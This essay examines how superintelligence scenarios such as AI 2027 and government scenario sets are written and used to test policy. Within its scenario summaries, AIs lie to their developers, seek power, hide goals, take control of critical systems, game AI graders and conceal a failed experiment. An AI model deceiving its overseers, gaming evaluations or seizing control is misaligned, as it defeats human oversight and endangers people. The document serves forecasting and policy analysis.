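# Writing scenarios about superintelligence: how it is done, what it reveals and what it is worth

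## What a superintelligence scenario is and where the practice came from

A superintelligence scenario is a concrete account, usually with dates, of how artificial intelligence might come to exceed human ability and what would follow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and by the end of that year produce AI far beyond any human. OpenBrain's researchers catch their AI lying to them while a Chinese rival is only months behind, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues developing the AI, which eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a less capable model and lets outside researchers in. A committee of company leaders and officials ends up in command of an obedient superintelligence,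 which it uses largely for good.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. His co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as skilled humans across cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when such systems might arrive, uses a very similar definition. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. Forecasters disagree a good deal about how long it would last, and in AI 2027 it takes less than a year.

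Such a short takeoff is conceivable because of a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and these do the next round of research faster. Kokotajlo's team track this process with a multiplier, which is how many times faster research on AI methods goes than it would without AI help. On the AI 2027 site, the multiplier is 4 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for full superintelligence. Readers who doubt this sequence will doubt most of the second half of the story, whatever they think of its politics.

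### Forecasts, explorations, plans and fiction

Researchers who study the future sorted scenarios into types well before anyone wrote scenarios about superintelligence. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers that use scenarios, cites a division made by Börjeson and co-workers in 2006. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a chosen target. Writing about superintelligence includes all three types, and there is also a large body of fiction on the subject. Readers often confuse these kinds of writing, so it helps to compare how each would treat the same event, a company handing its AI research over to AI systems.

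A scenario forecast is a dated narrative that gives its authors' best guess at what will happen. Its writer has to say when the handover occurs and how much difference it makes. Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain's methods improving 50% faster than they would without AI help by early 2026, and three times as fast in January 2027. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Progress on methods rises to only four times the unaided rate, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and the AI is worse at judging which experiments to run than it is at programming. They estimate that about half of past progress came from larger amounts of computing power, which coders cannot speed up, so the overall pace of AI progress roughly doubles. Someone who disagrees can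 point to the step where they would use a different number.

Because "best guess" is easy to misread, the team later added a clarifying note to the site. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (their mode). Their medians, the dates by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

Exploratory scenarios are sets of contrasting futures meant to cover the uncertainty, and their writers don't present any one of them as the prediction. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five in *Advanced AI*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, a technique in which the analyst lists the uncertain factors and the values each could take, then combines the values into coherent futures. In some of the resulting paths, AI capabilities level off. The effect of the handover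 of AI research can also vary within a set like this. It might transform the world in one future and change little in another. The writer need not say which is likelier, and a policymaker can ask whether a policy would work in both.

A prescriptive scenario describes, step by step, what its writers think should happen. The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* as a recommendation and not a prediction, though one it considers plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the automation of AI research is a danger that governments have to manage. Without intervention it would bring superintelligence in 2030, but decisive action by the United States and China delays this until 2040. Such a scenario has to explain things that a forecast of a race can leave out, above all why two rival governments would agree to slow down and how each would verify the other's compliance.

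A fiction writer can treat the same event as background. The introduction to *Stories*, a sequence of short fiction on the forum LessWrong, argues that the format forces writers to be concrete about how people, or AIs, experience a future, as well as about the future itself. A story about automated AI research might follow one researcher who comes to work and finds nothing left to do. It could accurately convey how that would feel without indicating whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2060.

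Kokotajlo distinguished forecasting from fiction in a podcast interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point in an argument, whereas he had tried to guess what would actually happen. He considers most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. He also pointed to the research and trend extrapolation behind AI 2027, which a novelist would not need.

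This distinction depends on what the writer was trying to do, which a reader cannot see on the page. Alexander's rewriting gave AI 2027 many of the pleasures of a thriller, though Kokotajlo maintains that the events remained the team's best guess. In an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most stories are written backwards, with the author starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, while reality runs the other way. The race ending of AI 2027 meets his standard, since the team wrote it with no particular ending in mind. The slowdown ending meets it only in part. The team reports in the footnotes that it was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They firmly deny mixing prediction with recommendation, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a branch steered towards a good outcome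 is weaker evidence of what they expect than one written without a chosen ending.

Accountability is easier to observe than intention. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about AI's future, lists limited accountability among the reasons why fiction is a poor guide. Audiences and critics reward novelists for things other than being right. The survey's other reasons are the need to entertain, the pressure to give AI a visible body such as a robot, and a lack of diversity in whose stories gain attention. A forecast with dates and quantities exposes its authors to correction in a way that a novel does not. But the survey finds that predictions by serious experts also tend to fare poorly, because of bias, partial perspectives and trends that do not run in straight lines. Sincerely trying to be right may be necessary for a useful forecast, but it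 is clearly not sufficient.

### From war planning to *AI 2040*

Barnett and colleagues trace scenario writing as a research method to the 1950s, when it was used in military planning, public policy and business strategy. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote out how a nuclear war might begin and proceed, so that officials would have to think about the particulars. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led the work there, explained in a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article that Shell's planners gave managers several contrasting futures instead of a single forecast, to change the assumptions behind their decisions.

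Much of this tradition does not claim to predict the future. Barnett and colleagues quote one definition in which scenarios help people recognise and reflect on the uncertainties they are likely to face, but are not meant to tell them what will happen. AI 2027 takes its narrative form from the planners but names predictive accuracy as its goal, a standard taken from forecasting.

The immediate reason people worried about advanced AI began writing scenarios was impatience with abstract discussion. In 2021, serious discussion of the subject used terms such as the growth of world output or the number of leading AI projects, and few people had written out a sequence of events. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had published short accounts of how things might go wrong, which Kokotajlo admired, but they gave almost no dates, durations or numbers. *What 2026 looks like* also quotes Buck Shlegeris,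 another AI safety researcher, pleading for someone to write a trajectory that gives world GDP in every year up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not write a consistent one himself, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

The vignettes workshop was an attempt to fill that gap. It was hosted by AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, and run by Kokotajlo and Katja Grace. The announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), invited people to write plausible future histories, read one another's, criticise the implausible parts, then revise and repeat. It gave sample criticisms, such as questioning whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in the story. Participants did not need to write well or hold realistic views, and they could come just to criticise.

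Kokotajlo told Sun that his memory of when this took place is unreliable. He first dated a vignettes workshop to 2019, when he had just joined AI Impacts, then corrected himself when he realised that his 2021 scenario must have started there. According to the announcement, the main event was held online on 25 and 26 June 2021, from 10 a.m. to about 4 p.m. California time. The announcement also mentions a trial day "months ago", which fits the two small workshops that AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) recorded that October. His first answer, 2019, seems to be the year he took the job rather than the year of any workshop.

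He relies on the same rusty memory for what people wrote. He recalls that some participants, including Kokotajlo, wrote a timeline that started in the present and gave dates for events. Many others treated the task as fiction and described a day in a character's life, such as a conversation in 2035 between a woman and her AI husband. Both readings were reasonable, because the announcement had asked for future histories without requiring dates. AI Impacts later grouped the two kinds together, listing the vignettes on its website under "fiction relevant to AI futurism".

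The organisers also had a rule that a writer should keep revising until objections to the story's realism subsided. This is a good way to remove blunders but a poor test of truth, because objections also subside when everyone present shares the same assumption. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios to begin with.

*What 2026 looks like* came out of the workshop and appeared on 6 August 2021. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, continuing this way to 2026. He had intended to go on until the story reached a final state such as extinction or utopia. In a later comment he said he stopped because AI systems take over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and he found that part difficult and confusing to write. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years off had accepted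 the published years without noticing where they led. A year-by-year scenario that ends early can therefore look much more moderate than its author's view.

The essay took him perhaps two months of half-time work. Its successor, *AI 2027*, took five people more than half a year and appeared on 3 April 2025. Sun suggested to him that the earlier essay's accuracy had helped give him the credibility to attempt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 and its call for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Meanwhile, scenario methods had spread through academic computing, mostly separately from this work. Barnett and colleagues found an average of two papers a year from 2015 to 2020, then 11, 14 and 15 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Of the 59 papers they reviewed, 21 dealt mainly with AI. The academic authors mostly had aims other than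 forecasting, such as learning what the people affected by a technology need from it or provoking ethical reflection.

### What practitioners claim for the method

People who write these scenarios make three claims for them, and a given scenario could bear out one while failing another.

Scenario writers claim, first, that writing a scenario improves their own thinking. AI Impacts said the main purpose of its vignettes was to check whether abstract views about AI, including the expectation of human extinction, have any plausible concrete version. Kokotajlo says that writing his 2021 scenario year by year made him ask what chatbots would say when millions of users asked them about their feelings, and how companies would react to the answers. He doubts that he would have considered the question otherwise. This is his own account of his thinking, and there is no evidence of what he would have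 learned by spending the same two months on ordinary reading and argument.

A bolder claim is that a scenario can indicate where events are likely to go. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that they set themselves an impossible task, comparable to predicting the course of a third world war, but defend the attempt by comparing it to the American military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. They do not expect every detail to come true, though Kokotajlo expects the story to broadly resemble what happens. The team also argue that concrete predictions will let people judge years later who was right.

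The remaining claim is that scenarios improve discussion. The AI 2027 team asked readers to argue with the scenario and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. In 2021, Kokotajlo had hoped to collect vignettes for strategy discussions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he then worked. He thinks that when knowledgeable people write down what they expect, they spread what they know and help others tell real understanding from bluster. Some critics, whose case Sun summarises, argue that AI 2027 has the opposite effect, because it hides how much influence people still have over the outcome and its authors' credentials make doom seem inevitable. If they are right, a successful scenario could leave its readers discussing fewer futures than before.

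## How one dated best-guess scenario is written

The claim that writing a scenario improves its authors' thinking is based largely on what the AI 2027 team say about their own work. They have described the process in several interviews and on the scenario's website, in enough detail for readers to follow it from the first draft to publication.

### Two drafts

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, said in the AXRP podcast episode *50* (Filan, 2026) that he wrote the first version in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. He was one of three people who worked on the project full-time. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy advocacy group, joined around the middle of that year. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time and took charge of the forecasts on computing power and security.

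Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* using the year-by-year method of *What 2026 looks like*. They began with the period up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. Kokotajlo dates the draft that became *AI 2027* to December 2024, so the discarded one was probably Lifland's version from early that year, though Lifland says many of its features survived.

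Starting again makes sense with this method, because a writer may not see what a choice in the 2025 section commits her to until she reaches 2027, when a lot of text already depends on it. But the team's claim to have had no particular ending in mind is harder to believe of a second draft than of a first, since the writers have already seen where the story goes.

They also had to decide what "best guess" means for a long story. Writing down the most likely event for every month produces a bad forecast. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome never includes it. Yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is about 67% (one minus 0.97 to the power of 36), so a story with none is too calm. The team settled for as much detail as they could manage while staying plausible, and never defined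 exactly what they were optimising. Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises. However, any particular surprise is very unlikely, which makes it easy to criticise.

### Playing out 2027

When the story reached 2027, the team would stop writing and run tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems. Kokotajlo had got stuck at the same point in 2021 and deleted the chapter, he told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview released with the scenario. This time the team considered turning one exercise directly into the scenario, but decided to write their own version of that stretch using ideas from the exercises. They say in one place that they ran about 25 exercises for the scenario and in another that they ran more than a dozen.

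The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page shows how far ahead the team think they can extrapolate. Their exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy, because that is the last period for which they feel they can make anything close to a robust prediction. They think that before then, major government intervention is unlikely, and so is security good enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. People argue most about the intelligence explosion, the committee's vote and the two endings, which all come after April 2027, in the part of the scenario the team trust least.

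### The supporting forecasts

AI 2027 comes with separate research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. By Lifland's account, not all of this research came before the story. The computing forecast came early, and the team used it more or less directly in the scenario. The work on AI goals also shaped the story. Nobody on the team knew what a misaligned superintelligence would want, so they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In that hypothesis, the AIs come to value power and other things that are useful for almost any goal for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, which was still higher than that of any other hypothesis on the list.

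The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI when the writing began. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had not yet done much training on those. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough.

The timelines model on the website came later. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The team extrapolated that trend to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding fully. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, while Lifland's was around 2031. Moving the story back a year or two, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little. The team used the takeoff forecast to help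 set the time between milestones, such as automated coding and automated research. Otherwise, Lifland says, the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits the supplements with turning a cool story into a research-backed contribution to debate. That is fair for computing power but too generous for the date. If Lifland is right about the order of work, the choice of 2027 never depended on the timelines model, so the errors critics later found in the model undermine that choice less than they appear to. But then the date rests mostly on one experienced person's judgment.

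### Politics by best guess

The team published no comparable forecast for politics, although a committee's vote decides which ending follows. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they first thought they would have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, then realised it would be over before they published. Their scenario has Vice President Vance winning in 2028. They had asked people at Washington think tanks, congressional staffers and AI policy specialists what to expect, but nobody knew, so they made a best guess. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. When that didn't happen, they wrote a future with no meaningful regulation, which Kokotajlo describes as reading the tea leaves.

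Vance's victory hardly matters to the plot, and Kokotajlo asks readers not to make much of it. The absence of regulation is much more important, because a law forcing OpenBrain to disclose its internal results early in 2027 could have shown the warning signs to many more people, months before the committee met. Readers who see precise figures for computing power beside these political events could easily assume that both are based on similar research.

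### Comments, the rewrite and the second ending

The team sent the draft out several times. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people left comments, and the team spent the next couple of months working through them and building the website. The people they thank by name include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who later recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI methods. Reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it, but Marcus's inclusion suggests that the team looked for criticism beyond their friends. By then the date and the speed of takeoff were already hard to change, so reviewers could correct details far more easily than the basic structure.

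Alexander was rewriting the text during the same months. He told Patel that what he first saw was "a giant, giant spreadsheet". Readers were hearing company leaders promise superintelligence within five years, but the chatbots they used could do little more than search the web. Alexander wanted to fill in the missing steps month by month so that the outcome would feel earned, as a fiction writer would put it. Lifland says Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else but probably contributed a great deal to its success. But prose can make a step feel earned by preparing the reader for it, without making the step any more likely to happen.

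The team wrote the second ending last, after finishing the race ending, to show a more hopeful continuation from roughly the same premises. Lifland gave Filan several reasons for including it: it shows which decisions separate success from failure, it appeals to a wider audience, and publishing only an ending in which everyone dies might have made the team look more certain than it was.

They had hoped to write an ending in which humanity survives even if a pause of two or three months is too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Every attempt needed geopolitical assumptions that they couldn't make realistic. In the published slowdown ending, the company has a lead of only a few months and its researchers can't be confident that their new methods work, but the methods happen to work. Filan suggested that the team had forecast what governments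 would do in this ending but had been somewhat wishful about alignment, and that they would do the reverse in their next scenario. Lifland agreed.

The failed drafts may be the most informative product of the exercise, since the team was looking for a safe ending and couldn't find one it believed. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* builds on the same idea, arguing that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. But a failed draft can also reflect its writers' limits. This team got stuck on diplomacy, with which it had far less experience than with AI.

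### What it cost

Kokotajlo gave Sun two estimates of the labour involved. One was five people for more than half a year, or over two and a half person-years. The other, which he gave while reassuring would-be writers that nobody expects the same of them, was five full-time people for a year, or five person-years. Lifland's description fits the lower estimate better, because he counts only three full-time writers, one of whom joined about nine months before publication.

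Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in two months of half-time work. That is about one person-month, so AI 2027 took at least thirty times as much work, and perhaps sixty. He said in the 2021 scenario that he had to make a lot up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that at many points he kept something that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of anything better and needed to move on.

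### What writing made the authors notice

Kokotajlo's question about what chatbots would say about their own feelings grew into a subplot of his 2021 scenario, which also covers their politics. In the story, a chatbot offends some group, screenshots spread, and the company retrains it to give approved answers. But those answers are dull, and users want personality. The companies compromise by having the chatbot explain that the question of AI feelings is speculative before it talks about its own. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his answer was partly right and partly wrong.

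A second example comes from an unpublished scenario that Kokotajlo wrote while at OpenAI. If one company is ahead and its AI has started to accelerate its own research, the companies a few months behind have a reason to raise the alarm about safety and call for transparency and regulation, whatever they said while they were leading. Kokotajlo says he had not realized this before he played out the rivalry step by step.

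In one of the tabletop exercises for AI 2027, a player proposed using very capable AI to build a lie detector that works on humans. That changed the game's treaty negotiations, because each side could test the other's leaders every day by asking whether they knew of any violation. A government could then cheat only if its own chain of command didn't notice. The president also used the device to test his subordinates' loyalty, and many failed. The game went on to a coup and a countercoup. Alexander lists lie detectors among the things that working on the scenario made him think about, and adds that officials could get around them by lying to their president about the real plan and then sending him to take the test in good faith.

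Another item on Alexander's list comes from combining two durations. He puts openly released AI models a year or two behind the leading companies' best systems, and takeoff in the scenario lasts about a year. When superintelligence arrives, the open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 and too weak to act as a check on it. A writer who has to say what the open models are doing in a particular month has to connect these two beliefs, which someone could otherwise hold separately for years. Alexander remained sceptical of the scenario's claim that superintelligence could transform industry within a year, even though American factories converted to war production in about three years.

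Kokotajlo told Collier that some possibilities look crazy until the writer works through them and finds that each step makes sense, while others look reasonable until the writer finds plot holes that can't be fixed. He recommends writing scenarios alongside ordinary forecasting, in which people give probabilities for specific events.

These authors are reporting on their own work, and there is no comparison group. The lie detector idea came from a game, so it is better evidence for bringing people together than for writing. The point about lagging companies doesn't depend on dates, and an economist might easily have reached it without a scenario. Alexander was also talking regularly to people who had thought about AI for years, and he says he learned a huge amount from them, so his list can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of those conversations. Kokotajlo's examples also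 have a selection problem, because he chose them afterwards. The same year-by-year writing led him to expect that AI propaganda would divide the internet into hostile territories by 2026, which presumably felt like an insight at the time but which he told Collier he basically missed.

A fair test would randomly assign people with similar knowledge to write a scenario, list arguments or read for the same length of time. It would then compare the considerations they raised and the accuracy of their later forecasts. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that writing led these authors to questions they had not asked, but it is unknown whether it raised more or better questions than another use of the time would have.

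### A version that takes 75 minutes

Few people can spend even one person-month on a scenario. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a workshop template, cuts the exercise to 75 minutes. Writers are asked to give their best guess in as much detail as the time allows, and not to write to entertain or to prove a point. The instructions say that anything so specific will turn out to be inaccurate, and that writers should make their scenario as accurate as they can while keeping it specific.

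The first 35 minutes cover the run-up to the first AGI. The suggested definition is stricter than the one in general use, since it requires AI as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, while also faster and cheaper than human labour. The writer can choose from seven groups of questions:

- When does the first AGI arrive?
- Who builds it, and how far behind are the others?
- What training method produces it?
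- Which safety techniques do its developers use?
- Who finds out soon afterwards, how, and what do they do?
- Does anyone steal the system or the secrets behind it?
- What goals does it have, if it makes sense to speak of goals?

The remaining 40 minutes cover what follows:

- Does the AGI automate AI research, and how much faster does research go?
- Does it lead to superintelligence, and if so how soon and how capable?
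- How do those who control it use it, and when can the public?
- What happens to the balance of power between countries?
- Do countries coordinate, and on what terms?
- What goals do later systems have?
- How does the story end for people on Earth, and who gets the resources of space?

That leaves five to six minutes for each group, and the template advises organisers to allow longer if they can. In a variant that Kokotajlo described to Sun, participants wrote for three hours and then spent an hour reading one another's work. The organisers taped the printed scenarios to a wall, with the fastest futures at one end and the slowest at the other. Kokotajlo suggests that two writers then look for the first point where their stories diverge. A writer with less time can start from AI 2027, accept it up to the first event that seems wrong, and continue from there.

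### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its dates and numbers are not forecasts. A writer begins work in October 2026. In the first stage, she puts the first AGI in March 2031, at an American company, with the nearest Chinese company nine months behind. The developers train it on long simulated office projects graded by other AI systems, and use an older model to check its reasoning for signs of deceit. About 300 employees know within a week, and the White House knows within a month. Nobody steals the system, because the company has tightened its security. She writes that the AI's goal is to produce work that the graders will approve. She then sees that this differs from producing good work, and adds an episode in May in which the AI conceals a failed experiment.

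In the second stage, the AI triples the speed of the company's research. The writer has the United States offer China a treaty in December 2031 because the Chinese company is catching up. When she checks her dates, she finds that it is actually falling further behind, so her reason for the treaty no longer holds. From March to December, the American company makes 27 months of ordinary progress and the Chinese company makes nine. The Chinese company has only just built what the Americans had in March, and the gap has grown from nine months of ordinary progress to 27.

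She could save the treaty by going back and letting China steal the system, which would speed up Chinese research too and keep the race close. But half an hour ago she judged a theft unlikely, and changing that now would mean writing backwards from an ending she likes. She drops the treaty and asks what an American government would do with such a long lead. She decides it would spend 2032 fighting the company over who commands the AI. Superintelligence arrives in mid-2033, delayed by experiments that have to wait for computing power. With four minutes left, she writes only two sentences about what happens to humanity and forgets to cover space.

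A colleague who expects AGI to speed up research by only a tenth can now see that, on his figure, the gap in December is about ten months, the race is still close, and her treaty is possible again. The politics of the whole story depend on how much AGI speeds up research, and they now know they disagree about that number.

Her scenario contains no events before 2031, so she can't check any of it for more than four years. The template encourages this weakness. AI 2027 avoids it by starting from the present. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes a plan to write one or two scenarios about the coming months and years, wait a few months, see what came true, and revise the method. She could do the same by adding a page on 2027 before she leaves the room.

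## How sets of contrasting scenarios are built and used to test policy

In the invented example, the writer and her colleague disagreed about how much AGI would speed up research. An official who has to choose a policy before anyone knows the answer can ask for a scenario based on each of their estimates. People who write exploratory scenarios do this for several unknowns at once.

### From 729 combinations to five stories

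The method starts from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both influential and unknown. It usually has six steps:

1. List the critical uncertainties.
2. Give each one a few possible values.
3. Combine the values in every possible way and discard the combinations that make no sense.
4. Choose a few of the survivors that differ a lot from one another.
5. Write a story for each.
6. Try a policy out in every story, and change it where it fails.

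Six uncertainties with three values each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. If two values are incompatible, scenario writers can discard every combination that contains both, so they don't have to examine all 729 one by one.

Suppose the six uncertainties include the pace of AI progress (slows, continues, takes off), job losses (few, some, many) and adoption (low, medium, high). An analyst decides that slow progress can't cause many job losses. The other four uncertainties can combine in 81 ways, so this removes 81 of the 729 combinations and leaves 648. She then rules out a take-off with few job losses, which removes another 81 and leaves 567. Finally, she rules out a take-off with low adoption. That also covers 81 combinations, but she has already removed 27 of them, so 513 remain.

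Three confident judgements have removed less than a third of the list, so most of the narrowing from 729 to five has to come from step four, where someone decides which futures deserve a policymaker's attention.

The judgements can also be wrong. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. But it warns that laws, culture or restricted access could hold adoption down even when capability is high, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. If that is possible, the analyst's last two rules each deleted futures she should have kept.

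### The UK government's two sets

The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, created its first set in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted more than 70 experts in total for this set and a companion paper on AI risks. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) made the results public about a year and a half later.

That first set had five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. The team defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and cut the list to 13, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The published scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. "Unpredictable Advanced AI", for example, gets 5 for capability and access, 2 for use, and 1 for both safety and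 global cooperation.

The office published an updated set of scenarios in June 2026, working with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. It kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated out labour displacement as a sixth, because the old category mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. It also moved constraints such as computing power into the capability category, and rewrote the evidence and all the stories.

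The new scenarios fall into three groups. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", it continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, which comes close to superintelligence. The AIs in that scenario have developed concealed goals during training, and by 2030 they have significant control over critical systems.

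Augmented Growth, an economic boom in which humans stay involved in most work, is the only scenario with entirely new themes. The office added it to balance the risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

The range of futures has also shifted. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints", systems are only somewhat better than those of the early 2020s. In the 2026 set, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's, and in "Slow Burn" AI writes nearly all code, so no scenario shows what would happen if progress stopped this year. The 2026 set also has no scenario that combines very high capability with low use, as the 2023 set did, although the office names that combination as a possibility.

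Both sets leave out any new action by the UK government, an approach the office calls "policy off", because the scenarios are meant for testing British policies. If a scenario already contained a new British AI law, an official testing a different law would first have to work out what the fictional one had done. The office admits that it is implausible for the UK to do nothing until 2030. The omission is tolerable because other governments do act in the scenarios and the UK has limited influence over frontier AI, but an American set written the same way would leave out one of the main actors.

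A test might examine a state retraining scheme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI, a policy invented here as an example. In Slow Burn, AI displaces mainly junior staff in fields such as accountancy and customer service, and few new roles appear, so a small scheme would help some people and a large one would waste money. In Augmented Growth, there are many new jobs to train for, and the scheme does well. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers while the profits go mostly overseas, so the scheme has far more applicants, fewer jobs for them and probably less tax revenue to fund it. In Take-Off, it makes little sense to train anyone for cognitive work.

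The official might keep the scheme but add a rule that moves its budget into income support once job losses pass some level. That improves the policy, but she still doesn't know how much to spend on it, because the office says that estimating how likely each scenario is falls outside its scope.

According to the office, departments across government have used the first set to stress-test policies and regularly ask for it. This is good evidence that officials want such a tool, but knowing whether it improves their decisions would require a record of what they changed and how the changes turned out.

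### How the Centre for Future Generations made its choices

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and has published a detailed account of the process. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. The team dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan as too far upstream, because it would affect AI through chip supply and great-power rivalry, and job losses as too far downstream, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

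Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster, even if nobody deploys them to do so. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers.

CFG gives four examples of what it discarded:

- an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without it
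- a developer at least a year ahead of all its rivals while the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is a multilateral agreement
- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because alignment matters less when AI is weaker
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without large-scale misuse.

Together, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Only the rule about lead times removes something close to a contradiction. The rule about the race is open to dispute, since a government might race for a technology years before it is decisive because it expects it to become so. CFG says it dropped harmless open-weight models because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because they were unlikely. The number of stories that go badly therefore reflects CFG's priorities and can't be used to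 estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

Two errors in the write-up show how easily this bookkeeping goes wrong. CFG defines a narrow American lead as less than a year but explains the rule using a lead of at least a year, and with that figure the contradiction disappears. Its notation for the open-weight rule also excludes the futures with inadequate guardrails, which CFG meant to keep. The published stories include open-weight misuse, so at least the second error does not seem to have affected them.

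The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, a number chosen partly to avoid overwhelming readers. They drafted each one year by year, and several shared an opening until an event made them diverge. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government gave feedback. CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. It sent out a first draft in September 2024, held structured sessions in November and took further comments until April.

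CFG had assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both as alternative endings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts. CFG also drew on *What 2026 looks like*, used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper bound, and exchanged ideas with Convergence Analysis, a research group that runs its own scenario programme and founded the AI Scenarios Network. Any resemblance between CFG's fastest scenario and AI 2027 is weak evidence for either, because their authors had been reading one another's drafts.

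The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls for lack of good training data, and in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people gradually find good uses for cheap, modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. A research collective removes that model's safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

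A European official could use this pair to test a ban on publishing the most powerful models. If the run fails, the ban takes useful tools away from hospitals and small companies and prevents little harm. If it succeeds, a ban passed before late 2027 might prevent a disaster, whereas the laws in the story come only after the model is on the internet and nobody can recall it. The official has to decide before knowing which ending will come true, so she might prefer a rule that applies only to models that pass some test of hacking ability. She would then have to ask whether anyone could run that test in time.

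### Making a policy's supporters write the story

In both of these sets, the people who write the futures are testing someone else's policy. Scenario scrutiny instead requires a policy's own supporters to write the story in which it works. The AI Futures Project suggests asking at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each government or company has already done everything that serves its own interests. If one of them hasn't, the writer may be relying on it to ignore an obvious opportunity.

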